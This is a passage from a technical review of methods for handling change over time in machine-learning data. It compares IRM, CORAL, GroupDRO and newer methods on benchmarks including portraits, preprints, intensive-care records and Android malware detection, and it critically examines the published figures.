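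| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Preprint subjects | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 90.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 | 30.5 |
| CORAL | 88.6 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 31.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.4 | 67.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| Recent model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolated model | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |

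IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO trail ERM on all four datasets, including on worst-period scores. On the preprints and satellite images, the gaps are much smaller than in the fixed-split test. For example, IRM trails by 3.4 points on the preprints instead of 10.2. On the portraits and headlines, all three objectives do worse relative to ERM than in the fixed-split test.

In the published table, IRM and A-GEM, a method that replays stored examples from earlier periods, have the same averages, worst-period scores and standard deviations on the portraits and the preprints. Two such different methods are unlikely to match to the second decimal place by chance, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. If the figures belong to A-GEM, the table has no valid IRM score for those two datasets, and the evidence that IRM does worse than ERM would come only from the headlines and satellite images, where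 the gaps are 1.1 and 2.3 points. The CORAL and GroupDRO rows don't have this problem.

The recent model beat ERM by 4.5 points on the preprints and by 1.2 on the headlines. It was only half a point ahead on the portraits and half a point behind on the satellite images. None of the three objectives did better than pooling in this test, so when new labels arrive regularly, updating the model would improve predictions of preprint subjects much more than adding any of the objectives.

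### Averaging and extrapolating parameters

Madaan and colleagues also asked whether the sequence of past models could itself be used to predict a better one. If θ_i is the list of parameters after training on period i, averaging forms

θ_new = Σ_i α_i · θ_i,

where the weights α_i are not negative and sum to 1. Extrapolation continues the last change instead:

θ_new = θ_t + α · (θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

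In the three-period example from the discussion of GroupDRO, the coefficient was 1, then 1.2, then 2. Equal averaging gives 1.4, the same as ERM, while extrapolation with α = 1 gives 2.8. The excess error of extrapolation is only 0.04 if the next coefficient is 3, but it is 3.24 if the coefficient returns to 1, which is worse than anything in the earlier table.

In the real tests, both ideas did worse than the recent model on all four datasets. Averaging brings back parameters that suit older data. Extrapolation did worst of all, and when Madaan and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by choosing α on future news summaries, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value means that the best prediction lay in the opposite direction from the latest change. (Extrapolation's satellite score is unreliable, because the table gives a worst-period accuracy of 14.7%, which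 can't be higher than the average of 12.5%.)

The problem is partly specific to neural networks. Extrapolation worked well in a simulated linear regression, where each relation corresponds to one set of coefficients. A neural network can represent the same function with many sets of parameters, so a change in parameters may not reflect a change in the data. Fine-tuning each model from the previous one keeps successive parameters close together and improved both averaging and extrapolation, but not enough to beat the recent model.

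Slightly shrinking the recent model's parameters, which tends to make it less confident, was the only adjustment that did no harm. On yearly news summarization, it slightly improved average perplexity, from 7.58 to 7.56. On the four Wild-Time datasets, tuning resulted in no shrinkage.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on new algorithms than on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data change. That seems right for extrapolation, which assumes that the last change will continue. A forecaster would need some reason to believe this before extrapolating.

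### Scores from papers on evolving domains

Papers that propose methods for evolving domains (environments that change in a sequence) often include IRM and CORAL as baselines, and they add some datasets that Wild-Time lacks. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses seven datasets: four from Wild-Time, two sets of photographs that people uploaded between 2007 and 2014, and a set of handwritten digits that rotate by 10 degrees from one period to the next.

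In *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used another seven. They trained on the first half of the periods, chose settings on the next sixth, and tested on the last third. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the first study's training and test periods, and all scores are average accuracy on the test periods.

| Study | Data | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
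|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Portraits (16, 5) | 88.5 | 94.5 | 91.8 |
| | Rotated digits (6, 3) | 92.1 | 85.1 | 79.1 |
| | Satellite images (13, 3) | 59.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| | Photographs, 10 classes (5, 5) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| | Photographs, 100 classes (5, 5) | 63.2 | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| | Headlines (4, 3) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| | Preprint subjects (9, 7) | 52.4 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
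| He and colleagues | Circle (simulated) | 49.9 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| | Sine (simulated) | 63.0 | 63.2 | 51.6 |
| | Rotated digits | 43.6 | 39.0 | 44.5 |
| | Portraits | 87.8 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| | Traffic-camera images | 66.3 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| | Electricity supply | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| | News articles from Mashable | 65.9 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

In the first study, both objectives trail ERM on six of the seven datasets. The exception is the portraits, where IRM is 6 points ahead. I suspect that this gain is due more to an unlucky ERM run than to invariance, particularly since IRM trails ERM on the portraits in the second study. ERM had the lowest portrait score of all ten methods in the first study, and ERM trained on one period after another reached 94.7%, slightly more than IRM. ERM's accuracy on the portraits also varied a lot between runs in Wild-Time.

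The rotated digits are the clearest case of a steady trend. The models are trained on rotations up to 50 degrees and tested on 60, 70 and 80. On the first test period, ERM scored 98.2%, IRM 95.1% and CORAL 93.0%. On the hardest, they scored 83.9%, 72.5% and 63.0%, so ERM's lead over both grew considerably. Rotation doesn't change a digit's label, so this is almost entirely covariate shift. Making features agree across the training rotations evidently did not make them agree at larger ones.

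In the second study, IRM and CORAL each beat ERM on two datasets, all of them simulated or artificially rotated. Two of the four gains are on Circle, a two-class task where all three methods score close to chance. Methods designed for evolving data reached up to 85% on Circle, so its trend can be learned.

### One result in the objectives' favour

In the worst-period scores of He and colleagues, however, CORAL (54.3%) and IRM (52.7%) both beat ERM (51.9%) when averaged over the seven datasets. A user who cares most about bad periods might therefore accept a slightly lower average across periods.

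All of that advantage comes from the traffic-camera images, where ERM's worst-period accuracy was 29.9%, compared with 43.1% for IRM and 50.9% for CORAL. Without this dataset, ERM has the highest average worst-period accuracy of the three, at 55.5%.

The traffic camera task comes close to the problem that IRM was designed for. The task is to tell whether an image contains a vehicle, and most of the images with vehicles were taken in daylight, so a model can learn to rely on the light instead of the vehicle. An objective that discouraged this might well prevent a severe drop in accuracy in a period when daylight no longer predicted vehicles.

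But it is not clear that invariance was responsible. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples and does not try to find stable features, scored 52.3% in its worst period. Another method that matches feature distributions across periods, as CORAL does, scored 29.4%, no better than ERM. Finding out what made the difference would take repeated runs and a test of whether the light affects the CORAL model's predictions.

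### Tuning, training and chance

These tests may have put the three objectives at a disadvantage. Madaan and colleagues took their penalty weights from Wild-Time instead of tuning them for the streaming test, and there are signs that some models in Wild-Time had not trained properly.

On the preprints, every method trained for 6,000 steps of 64 titles each, or 384,000 titles, which is little more than a third of the training data. A penalty that slows learning would be especially harmful in such a short run. Liu and colleagues made five full passes through their training titles, and IRM's accuracy was about 46%, compared with 36% in the shorter run. The splits are not identical, but longer training probably explains much of that gain. ERM also improved and stayed 6.5 points ahead of IRM.

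The portraits also show that IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO can do badly with less training data. When Yao and colleagues trained on 30% of the data at each timestamp instead of 90%, ERM's accuracy on later portraits fell by only 2.5 points, to 77.1%, while the other three fell to about 60%. Their accuracy on past portraits also fell sharply, with standard deviations of 12 to 20 points between runs, so some runs must have failed almost completely. This is a practical disadvantage of the three objectives, but better settings might have fixed it.

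More thorough tuning did not change the overall result in a benchmark of tabular data from industry. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tried 20 random settings for each method, repeated the whole search three times, and chose settings by performance on validation data that had also shifted. The tasks were to predict air temperature and the power use of cargo ships, the latter from simulated and from real sensor data. The test data differ from the training data in wind speed or climate as well as in time, so the results do not isolate the effect of change over time.

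CORAL's average error on simulated ships was 916 kW, slightly lower than ERM's 932 kW. On real ships, the average error was 1,576 kW for ERM, 1,679 kW for CORAL and 1,784 kW for GroupDRO. For temperature, all three errors were within 0.01 °C of one another. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeats.

He and colleagues' design also partly addresses the complaint about tuning. They chose settings using data from a later period than the training data, so tuning could detect whether a penalty helped on new data. IRM and CORAL still had lower averages than ERM.

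Three or five runs measure how much the result varies with the random seed, but each fixed-split score also depends on one period of history. More runs on 2016–2018 headlines would not show how the methods would have scored if the election or the scandals of those years had been different. The streaming tests help a little because they use many starting dates, but their test periods overlap.

### Would larger networks change the result?

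The largest networks in these direct comparisons are DistilBERT, a compressed language model, and the image networks DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, all very small compared with current AI models. Madaan and colleagues used language models with up to 770 million parameters to study averaging, extrapolation and shrinking, but reported no IRM, CORAL or GroupDRO scores for them. Yao and colleagues tried several other networks, but only with ERM, fine-tuning and a method that blends examples with the same label. Replacing DistilBERT with the larger BERT raised ERM's accuracy on later preprints from 45.9% to 47.5%.

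It is hard to say how a larger model would change the comparison. A model pretrained on varied data may already have features that are stable over time, so IRM or GroupDRO might only need to choose among them. But a larger network can also fit every past period more closely, which, as earlier sections explained, shrinks IRMv1's penalty and leaves GroupDRO with almost no difference between periods to act on. I expect the second effect to be stronger unless the user freezes most of the network or regularizes it strongly, but these benchmarks don't test that.

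### Were the environments unsuitable?

The most serious objection to these results is that time periods were the wrong environments. IRM needs environments in which spurious relations differ, but Wild-Time uses data chosen for gradual change, so neighbouring periods are often very similar. Overlapping windows make them even more similar, and the hospital tasks had only two training periods. On this view, the benchmark tested IRM under conditions where its theory predicts failure.

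Some results support this. Separate windows helped IRM on the satellite images, and Lin and colleagues' method for continuous time did better than IRM on the portraits. Yao and colleagues suggest that a relation may be invariant only for a limited period, so a model would have to learn when to replace it.

But the reply doesn't make the objectives useful for forecasting. Researchers have divided the data into single years, overlapping windows, separate windows and four-year blocks, and the objectives didn't beat ERM with any of these divisions on satellite images or preprints. GroupDRO also did worse than ERM, although, unlike IRM, it doesn't need periods to reveal a spurious relation. If IRM works only with environments that nobody can identify beforehand, it is of little use for forecasting.

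The reply is stronger where people know in advance which conditions change and expect them to return. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for time series, divides Australian electricity use into 13 environments by month and holidays, and the goal is a model that does well in all of them. Holidays are rare, so a model with a low average error can still predict them badly. Next year will have the same months and holidays, so doing well in each past environment is a much more sensible goal than it is for a stream of new preprint topics.

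## Results on hospital records and malware

Wild-Time's hospital tasks had only two training periods and three runs per method. Guo and colleagues tested IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO under better conditions on intensive-care patients from the same Boston database, using three training periods and training 20 networks for each combination of task and method.

### Intensive care in Boston

The four tasks were to predict death, a long stay, ventilation and sepsis. Guo and colleagues trained on 85% of the patients from 2008–2010 and 2011–2013 and 45% of those from 2014–2016. They chose settings on another 35% of the patients from 2014–2016, the period closest to the test years, and tested the models on 15% of the patients from 2017–2019. Each patient appears only once, so nobody is in both the training and test data.

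Adding data from 2011–2016 to the 2008–2010 training set improved ERM's AUROC on 2017–2019 patients by up to 0.049. The newer data may not explain all of this gain, because the larger training set also had about three times as many patients. ERM trained on 2017–2019 data still scored up to 0.071 higher.

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO did little to close that gap. Some models performed significantly better than ERM models trained on the same years, and some performed significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. Two other methods that match distributions across periods, one of them adversarial, did no better.

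The abstract gives the range of AUROC differences as −0.003 to 0.050, but the main text does not make clear which score was subtracted from which. If positive numbers favoured the new methods, the best result would match the largest gain from six more years of data, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the methods failed. The numbers are more likely ERM's score minus the other method's. In that case the best method scored 0.003 above ERM and the worst scored 0.050 below it, which is not a small loss.

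The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. For the 0.090 drop in sepsis prediction, the published 95% interval is 0.080 to 0.101. The test sets contain only about 100 patients with sepsis for 2008–2010 and about 110 for 2017–2019. By a standard approximation, chance differences in which patients were included could change the drop by about 0.08 in either direction. The published interval therefore seems to reflect mostly the variation between the 20 networks. This problem affects comparisons between methods less, because all the methods are scored on the same patients, but some of the "significant" differences might not appear in another sample.

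Tuning had selected small penalties, but performance did not improve when Guo and colleagues increased them, so weak penalties do not easily explain the result.

They also tried an easier problem, in which the hospital already has some future records but not their outcomes. CORAL and the other two matching methods used between 100 and 1,500 such records from 2017–2019, and the number of records made no meaningful difference. In the earlier example of 100 patients, adversarial matching with 1,500 records misses 3 sepsis cases and raises 28 false alarms, compared with 3 and 29 for ERM. This is some evidence that new kinds of patient were not the main problem, since matching past features to future ones should help most when that is the problem. A weak penalty could have given the same result, though.

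### Features learned from the whole hospital

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, many of the same researchers then changed the features instead of the training objective. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data without labels for any particular task. Their model treated a patient's record at Stanford's hospitals as a sequence of days and learned to predict the next day's codes for diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures. They then froze the network, used it to turn each patient's history into 800 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each task.

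The baseline was a logistic regression on simpler features, such as whether a code or abnormal test result appeared in the record during a given period. The researchers trained both models on 2009–2012 and tested them on 2013–2016 and 2017–2021. The table shows how far AUROC fell from its 2009–2012 level on the three tasks with the clearest differences.

| Task | Test years | Fall with simple features | Fall with pretrained features |
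|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | Average of both periods | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

The pretrained features also gave higher AUROC in both past and future years on every task except readmission. Calibration results were mixed, so a hospital that acts on a fixed risk threshold might benefit less than these figures suggest.

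The pretrained network ranked patients at least as well as networks of the same design trained from scratch for each task, so the type of network doesn't seem to explain the gain. Pretraining on more patients, up to 1.8 million, helped further, but the larger sets also included later years, so the effects of size and recency are hard to separate.

The researchers suggest that pretraining produces a more complete view of the patient, and that this view's relation to the outcome changes less than that of any single code. This is close to the property IRM is designed to find, but they used no invariance penalty. They also didn't compare the model with IRM, CORAL or GroupDRO, so the study does not show that pretraining is better than those objectives on the same records.

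### Later clinical papers that report gains

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, used the Boston database again, with a larger set of 353,238 hospital visits. They trained models on visits from before 2014 to predict readmission within 15 days and death within 90 days of discharge, then tested them on later visits. The table gives AUROC on the later patients.

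| Method | Readmission | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.665 | 0.861 |
| IRM | 0.668 | 0.876 |
| Adversarial matching across time periods | 0.673 | 0.873 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.690 | 0.899 |
| Ordinary training on the later years | 0.693 | 0.898 |

Their method nearly matches a model trained on the later years, a much better result than any in Guo and colleagues' study. It groups similar patients separately by each type of information, such as diagnoses or prescriptions, and trains a different classifier for each group instead of looking for one rule that holds in every period. A fever, for example, may be a normal response in someone with a viral infection and a warning sign in someone with heart disease. The grouping method matters a lot. With plain k-means clustering and the same number of groups, AUROC fell to 0.670 for readmission and 0.886 for death.

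IRM's small gains are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues list it among the methods that don't need environment labels, although IRM is defined in terms of environments. If they treated all the training data as one environment, the penalty would only have measured whether predictions were too extreme or too cautious overall.

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, focused on the October 2015 change in diagnosis codes. They used insurance claims from people with coronary artery disease to predict heart failure or stroke, and translated the old codes into the new system. The performance of a model trained on data up to 2013 still declined, slowly at first and then sharply in the last three months of 2015.

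Their remedy weights each patient from before the change so that the weighted frequencies of diagnosis codes match those of October to December 2015. They tested it on patients from 2016 onwards and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more cases with fewer false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5, because they matched each case with one control.

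In the comparison with other remedies for drift, ordinary training scored between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the disease and how far ahead the model had to predict. Reweighting added 0.002 to 0.020. An adversarial method that treated each year as an environment added less than 0.01.

The comparison gives both remedies an advantage, because they used the three months of new data and ordinary training did not. A fairer baseline would have been ordinary training on the old and new data together, as in Guo and colleagues' comparison for 2008–2016. The matched design also keeps the share of cases at one half in every period, which removes the label shift that can harm feature matching.

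Other recent gains come from transfer between groups of patients rather than from past to future. In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to remove evidence about a disease that comes only from how a hospital or study selected its patients. For instance, if a clinic enrols older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger healthy people, a model can learn to rely on age. In exploratory tests, they transferred models that predict death between the Boston database and one covering many American hospitals. Their method beat a matched ERM model by 0.036 AUROC in one direction and 0.035 in the other.

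Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, trained on diabetes patients of one racial group and tested on the others, improving on their baselines by about 0.02 on average. All their records date from 1999–2008, and they did not test on later years. These results suggest that learning stable features can help with medical records, but differences between existing groups may be easier to handle than future changes.

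### Training a malware detector on one year

Some of the drift in malware is deliberate, unlike in hospital records, because people who write malicious apps disguise or rewrite their code to avoid detection. New families of malware also replace old ones. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, report decade-long gains over ordinary training.

The malware experiments used 357,344 Android apps dated from 2014 to June 2025, including 48,707 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if more than four security vendors had flagged it. The models were trained only on apps from 2014, with each month as an environment, and tested on all later apps.

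TIF trains in two stages. In the first, the network learns to classify apps within each month, while a contrastive loss pulls the features of similar apps together. Each class has several learned reference points, so different malware families can form separate clusters. This stage is meant to give the network a rich set of features before any penalty restricts them, because IRM often trains poorly from a random start.

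The second stage applies the contrastive loss to all the months together and adds the penalty

(1/m) · Σ_e ‖∇_{s_e | s_e=1.0} R_e(s_e·Φ)‖²,

where m is the number of months and s_e is a multiplier for month e. Zheng and colleagues present the separate multipliers as an improvement on IRMv1, which uses a single one. But their published algorithm resets every multiplier to 1 before computing the gradients. Since each gradient depends only on its own month's loss, this gives the same penalty as IRMv1, apart from averaging over the months instead of summing. The second stage is therefore a fairly direct test of IRMv1 on features that have already had some training.

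They applied TIF to three detectors. DeepDrebin uses an app's permissions, function calls and web addresses, Malscan uses the pattern of sensitive function calls, and BERTroid uses only permissions. The score is macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless apps), averaged over the months of each year.

| Detector | Training | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
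| DeepDrebin | Ordinary | 0.859 | 0.726 | 0.689 | 0.616 |
| | TIF | 0.928 | 0.794 | 0.717 | 0.654 |
| Malscan | Ordinary | 0.842 | 0.713 | 0.676 | 0.600 |
| | TIF | 0.902 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.636 |
| BERTroid | Ordinary | 0.771 | 0.686 | 0.609 | 0.547 |
| | TIF | 0.833 | 0.726 | 0.653 | 0.588 |
| Drebin (linear) | Ordinary | 0.858 | 0.724 | 0.645 | 0.595 |
| | T-stability | 0.824 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.636 |

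TIF beat ordinary training for every detector in every year. In 2015 it came close to a detector retrained each month on newly labelled apps. Scores still fell over time, and DeepDrebin with TIF scored lower in 2018 than DeepDrebin with ordinary training did in 2016. The 2025 scores are less certain because that year's test set has only 116 malicious apps.

T-stability, an older method in the last row, restricts features whose behaviour changes over time. It did worse than ordinary training at first, but by 2021 it scored 0.716 with a linear classifier, almost equal to TIF's 0.717 with a neural network. TIF's advantage over this much simpler method was therefore mostly in the early years.

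The other baselines were weaker. Grouping functions with similar meanings barely changed DeepDrebin's scores, and extra training on difficult apps lowered them considerably. Zheng and colleagues didn't include CORAL, GroupDRO or plain IRM as baselines.

### How much the IRM penalty helped

Zheng and colleagues also trained DeepDrebin with parts of TIF removed, which helps separate the effect of the penalty from that of the contrastive loss.

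| Training | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.859 | 0.752 | 0.713 | 0.689 | 0.638 |
| First stage only | 0.902 | 0.783 | 0.747 | 0.704 | 0.637 |
| First stage, then penalty | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.765 | 0.731 | 0.662 |
| First stage, then contrastive loss | 0.913 | 0.782 | 0.742 | 0.720 | 0.658 |
| First stage, then both (TIF) | 0.928 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.717 | 0.665 |

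The first stage accounts for 0.043 of the total gain of 0.069 in 2015, so most of that year's improvement came before the penalty. Adding the penalty after the first stage made almost no difference in 2015 but raised the score by 0.027 in 2021. This is the pattern one would hope for from an objective that favours lasting signals over short-lived ones.

But the second stage may also help by training the network for longer. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, since both methods have a second stage with the contrastive loss and only TIF has the penalty. The penalty added 0.015 in 2015, 0.033 in 2017 and a peak of 0.044 in 2018, but its effect was close to zero from 2020 to 2022. Each method was run three times, and TIF's standard deviations were about 0.004 to 0.011, so the gains in the middle years are probably real.

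IRM-style training therefore did help here, at least for a few years and when added to contrastive features. The results don't show whether plain IRM would have helped, because no variant adds the penalty without the first stage.

The choice of environments mattered about as much as the penalty. TIF scored lower in 2015 (0.915) but higher in 2021 (0.750, compared with 0.717) with quarters instead of months. Zheng and colleagues suggest that splitting by month reveals subtle recent changes, while splitting by quarter gives a stronger contrast for long-term drift. A developer in early 2015 would have had to choose between months and quarters without seeing either result. Twelve environments of equal size gave only 0.905 in 2015, even though the monthly split also had twelve.

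TIF's average improvement was 5.8% on malware families that had appeared in the training data and 3.2% on new ones. This makes sense if the network learned to recognise behaviour that a family keeps as its code changes, and other families share only some of that behaviour.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate such behaviour with Airpush, a family of apps that push unwanted adverts. A 2014 version used a timer to show notifications every 24 hours. Restrictions in Android 8.0 forced a later version to work differently, but it still fetched adverts from the internet and ran in the background. Zheng and colleagues report that TIF relied more on general signals, such as whether the phone is in use or has a network connection, and less on specific functions.

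The published feature rankings only partly support this. On an adware family absent from training, ordinary DeepDrebin also ranked the signal for phone use among its top three features, and TIF's top ten included two addresses of one advertising company.

The features can also reduce the number of updates needed to keep a detector accurate. In a simulation covering 2015–2021, Zheng and colleagues updated the detector with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its F1 score fell below 0.90. TIF needed 38 updates, compared with 65 for an existing continual learning method. A real operator could not use this rule directly, since computing the F1 score requires the true labels of all the new apps.

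### Why malware and not intensive care?

The amount of data in each environment doesn't explain the difference. TIF had about 360 malicious training apps per month, while the three periods in Guo and colleagues' sepsis task had roughly 300 to 580 cases each. TIF had 12 environments instead of three, but they all came from a single year, and 12 is still far fewer than the thousands of features in an app.

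A more important difference may be that malware's purpose limits how it can change. An app that shows unwanted adverts has to fetch them and choose when to display them, whatever code its author uses. In 2014, the ten features that best separated malicious from harmless apps included some tied to this kind of behaviour, and all ten remained fairly stable in later years. Ordinary detectors still relied partly on less stable features, so a better training objective could reduce this reliance.

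Hospital records have some stable signals too, as the small decline in performance of the sepsis model based on vital signs showed. But *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* points out that a change in medical practice or coding can alter both the inputs and the definition of the outcome, so covariate shift and concept drift often occur together. For example, if doctors test for infection less often, a feature with a stable relation to the old sepsis label may not have one to the new label.

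The Boston task was also easier for ERM because the 2014–2016 training data included some patients admitted after the switch to ICD-10, so ERM could learn directly what the new codes meant. The malware detectors were trained only on apps from 2014, so their training data included none of the later changes. ERM trained on several years of apps might have closed some of the gap with TIF, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this in their main comparison.

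Incentives also differ, because researchers naturally put more effort into making their own method work. Guo and colleagues compared existing methods and had none of their own to promote, while TIF and the later clinical methods were proposed in the papers that report their success.

The malware result may not last if attackers adapt to it. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who deliberately exploit knowledge of how the detector works. Such an attacker could add or hide the signals TIF relies on. Hiding behaviour that the app needs to work would be harder, but a detector uses only the recorded features, which can be easier to fake.

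Better features helped in both fields. Contrastive training accounted for most of TIF's gain in 2015, and pretraining reduced the decline on two of Stanford's tasks without any penalty. Guo and colleagues applied IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO to fairly simple networks trained from scratch on very sparse records. Those networks may never have learned the stable features that the objectives were supposed to favour. Repeating the Boston experiment with a pretrained health-record model, with and without each objective, would test that explanation.

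## Methods that update part of the model or use the date

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO each produce a single rule for every date. Some newer methods instead keep the part of the rule that has been stable and re-estimate the rest. Others give the model each record's environment as an input, or give recent data more weight. In practice, the newer methods differ most in what they need after deployment, which ranges from only the date to a steady supply of new labels.

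### Splitting a coefficient into a fixed and a changing part

Lazzaretto and colleagues designed invariant subspace decomposition (ISD) for linear regression with coefficients that change over time:

y_t = x_t · γ_t + noise.

ISD splits the coefficients γ_t into a fixed part β and a remainder δ_t, so that γ_t = β + δ_t. It estimates β from all the data and δ_t from recent data. Estimating γ_t from recent data alone would ignore the earlier data, and estimating it from the whole history would give an average of old coefficients.

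The method rests on a definition of time-invariance. A coefficient vector β is time-invariant over the training period if, at every time t in that period,

Cov(y_t − x_t·β, x_t·β) = 0.

In other words, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the error at any time. If all variables have mean zero, this condition is equivalent to a zero IRMv1 penalty with squared loss. The example with two noisy bits showed that a predictor can satisfy this condition and still rely on an unstable feature. ISD is stricter because it also requires the coefficients to stay constant along whole directions (weighted combinations of the inputs).

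The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the history into windows, and estimate the inputs' covariances and the regression coefficients in each window.
2. Rotate the inputs into new combinations that form groups, so that combinations from different groups are uncorrelated in every window.
3. For each group, predict the label with the group's average coefficients and measure the correlation between predictions and errors in each window. If this correlation is small enough on average, treat the group as invariant.
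4. Fit one regression on the invariant groups, using the whole history. This gives β.
5. Subtract its predictions from the recent labels and regress what is left on the other groups, using recent data only. This gives δ_t.

The second step makes the split possible, because the coefficients of uncorrelated groups can be estimated separately. A forecaster with no recent labels stops after the fourth step and predicts with β alone.

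In the paper's two-dimensional example, the coefficients of both inputs change over the history, the first falling from 3.60 to 1.87 and the second rising from 0.23 to 1.23. But rotating the axes by 30 degrees gives one combination, 0.50·x1 + 0.87·x2, whose coefficient is exactly 2 throughout. The coefficient of the other combination, 0.87·x1 − 0.50·x2, falls from 3 to 1 and then, after the training period, to about −1.5. ISD learns the two combinations and the constant 2 from 1,000 past observations, so it has to estimate only one number from the latest 16 observations, while a rolling regression, which refits everything on a moving window, has to estimate two.

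### How much the split gains

With more inputs the saving is larger. Suppose d directions are invariant, and the forecaster has n historical and m recent observations. If the split is already known, Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that

error of rolling regression − error of ISD ≥ σ²·d/m − C·s²·d/n,

where σ² is the recent noise variance, s² is the largest noise variance in the history and C is a constant. Their simulation has ten inputs, seven invariant directions and a noise variance of 0.64. With 15 recent observations the first term is 0.30, and with 100 it is only 0.045. The second term is tiny with 6,000 historical observations. ISD can also adapt when there are fewer recent observations than inputs, where ordinary regression has no unique solution.

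The simulation roughly agreed with the theorem. ISD clearly beat rolling regression with windows of 15 and 20 observations, but the two performed similarly with windows of 50 and 100. Given the true split, ISD was always ahead, so errors in estimating the split cancelled the smaller gains. The researchers consider this estimation the method's main limitation because it is sensitive to noise and needs a long history.

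They also tried the method on a physical system, a tunnel in which a sensor measures light from a lamp and two small LEDs. The lamp shines through two polarizers, so its effect on the sensor depends on the angle between them, while the LEDs' effects do not. The researchers treated this angle as unknown. The table shows R² for predictors fitted on the first 7,000 observations and tested on the last 1,000, when the angle was very different.

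| Predictor | First 7,000 | Last 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part of ISD | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Least squares | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin effect | 0.477 | −2.194 |

An R² of −10.7 means that the mean squared error was almost twelve times the variance of the sensor readings. Even the maximin effect, which maximizes performance in the worst past period, did much worse than a constant prediction. ISD avoided this, but it explained very little of the variation because most of it came from the lamp. When ISD also used the latest eight labelled observations, it did slightly better than rolling regression on the same eight.

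Based on the physics, both LEDs should belong to the invariant part, but ISD found only one invariant direction, made up mostly of one LED. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest that this happened because the other LED's brightness was slightly correlated with the lamp's in the data. A stable input can therefore be left out of the invariant part because it is correlated with an unstable one.

The two noisy bits are an extreme case. Their sum and difference are the only perpendicular combinations that are uncorrelated in both training environments, and the best coefficient on each changes between environments. With unlimited data, ISD would find no invariant part and predict zero, although the steady bit alone is a good predictor. With limited data it could do worse, because the sum's coefficient changes so little that the correlation in the third step is only about 0.01, and a loose threshold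 would accept the sum as invariant. ISD would then give both bits a weight of 0.47, and its loss in the test environment would be 0.58, compared with 0.50 for always predicting zero.

### If the split itself changes

ISD's gains all depend on the split found in past data persisting. The invariant directions must keep the same coefficients and stay uncorrelated with the changing directions at all future times. The changing coefficients may move anywhere, including far outside their historical range, as in the examples above.

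This assumption fails when an invariance expires, and updating part of the model can then be worse than updating all of it. Suppose the constant coefficient of 2 in the two-dimensional example drops to 0. The fifth step adjusts only the other direction, so ISD would keep predicting with a coefficient of 2 until someone re-estimated the split. A rolling regression would adapt fully after 16 observations.

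A hospital could guard against this by repeating the third step on recent records. But with 16 observations, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.25, so the check would catch only large breaks. ISD suits a hospital that gets a few new outcomes quickly and has good reason to expect the stable part to last, for example because it knows how it makes a measurement.

### Static and changing causes

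ISD works only for linear models. SYNC, which He and colleagues proposed in their study of evolving domains, makes a similar split with a neural network. It assumes that some of the hidden factors behind an input are static and others change over time, and that both kinds include causes of the label and spurious factors. It also includes a "drift factor", which represents change in how the causes affect the label. In the traffic-camera task, for example, a vehicle's basic shape might be a static cause and the amount of daylight a spurious factor.

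Training combines several losses:

- **Reconstruction and prediction over time.** The network compresses each input into a static code and a dynamic code, from which it must be able to reconstruct the input. A recurrent network learns to predict each period's dynamic code from the earlier ones, and the drift factor gets similar treatment.
- **Separation.** A penalty on the mutual information between the two codes, a measure of their dependence, discourages them from storing the same thing.
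- **Selection of causes.** A contrastive loss pulls together the static codes of examples with the same label in neighbouring periods. A second one pulls each dynamic code towards the static codes of examples with the same label in the same period. Learned masks keep only a fixed share of each code, which the method treats as causal.

SYNC's classifier uses the two masked codes and the drift factor. Unlike the penalties in IRM and CORAL, SYNC's losses depend on the order of the periods, so it can learn a trend.

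He and colleagues prove that this training leads to the best causal predictor for each period. The proof assumes that causal factors are more alike than spurious ones among examples with the same label. They consider this easy to satisfy, but it may not hold for the traffic cameras. If most pictures of vehicles in two neighbouring periods show daylight, then daylight is also very similar across those pictures, and the contrastive loss does little to stop the model from using it.

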